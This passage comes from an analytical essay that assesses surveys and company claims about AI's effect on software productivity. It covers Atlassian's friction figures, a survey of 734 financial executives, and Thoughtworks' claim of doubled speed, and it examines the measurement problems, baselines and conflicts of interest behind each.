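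Schröder reports one of the most negative figures, that 72% have more friction in their work than before AI, but this may be a misreading. InfoQ reports that 28% have noticeably less friction. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 72% probably includes everyone whose friction stayed about the same.

Atlassian sells an AI coding tool, Rovo Dev, and the issue tracker Jira, so a finding that AI speeds up coding while coordination holds teams back would help it sell both. The finding could still be right, and it agrees with Chen and Stratton's evidence on review, which doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

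#### Financial executives

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives near the end of 2025. The executives worked in 48 US states and in every major industry except farming and government. They answered a more precise question, about how much AI had changed each of eleven outcomes at their company. The seven possible answers were little to no change, and increases or decreases of 1 to 5%, 5.1 to 10%, or more than 10%.

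The researchers took the midpoint of each range and averaged the answers. For 2025, the executives credited AI with about 2.1% more output per worker at firms with 500 or more employees and 1.7% more at smaller ones. Release speed was not among the eleven outcomes. The closest was revenue from new products, which rose by about 1.0% at large firms and 0.4% at small ones.

These gains are much smaller than those most software companies report, but the survey's scale couldn't record very large gains. An answer of "more than 10%" counted as 15%, so a firm that had doubled its output would have raised the average no more than one with a 15% gain. Most of the firms also aren't software companies, and the survey came before the agents of 2026. It is therefore weak evidence about software releases, though it is good evidence that AI had done little for the typical American company by late 2025.

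The executives also estimated larger productivity gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied (about 0.6% in 2025). Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements. That is reasonable, but executives could also be overestimating their gains, as developers did in METR's first trial.

A survey could measure release speed more accurately by asking for counts instead of impressions. It could ask, "How many features did your team make available to customers in the past three months, and how many in the same three months two years ago?" Many respondents would have to look up the answer, and it would be useful to know how many couldn't find it. According to Schröder, only 42% of the leaders in Atlassian's survey believed they were measuring the right things to demonstrate productivity gains from AI.

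### Thoughtworks' doubled speed

The software consultancy Thoughtworks makes a more typical claim than Anthropic's. *Quantifying AI adoption* (Malykhin, 2026) describes a path "from initial challenges to doubling speed", measured by how engineers complete tasks.

Completed tasks are a better unit than lines of code because someone has to consider each task finished. But the count can also rise because tasks have become smaller, so a reader should find out whether anyone checked for that.

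A company that says it has doubled its speed could mean either that each task takes half as long or that the team finishes twice as many tasks in the same time. If the team finishes twice as many by keeping twice as many in progress, each task still takes as long as it did before.

The choice of baseline is especially important when a company says it struggled with an AI tool before speeding up. If a team normally finished 10 tasks a week, dropped to 7 while learning the tool and then reached 14, it is twice as fast as at its low point but 40% faster than it was without AI.

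The number of teams the consultancy could have written about also matters. Suppose 20 teams each complete about ten tasks a fortnight, and their real speed never changes. If tasks finish roughly independently, there is about a five in six chance that at least one team's count will double or more from one fortnight to the next by luck alone. Several months of data, or results from every team, would largely rule out luck as the explanation.

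Thoughtworks sells software development and advice, so reporting a doubling helps it win clients. The claim is still plausible for individual tasks, given how capable agents had become by September 2026. To support a claim about releases, Thoughtworks would need the dates when finished work reached its clients' users, and many of those dates depend on the clients' own testers and managers.
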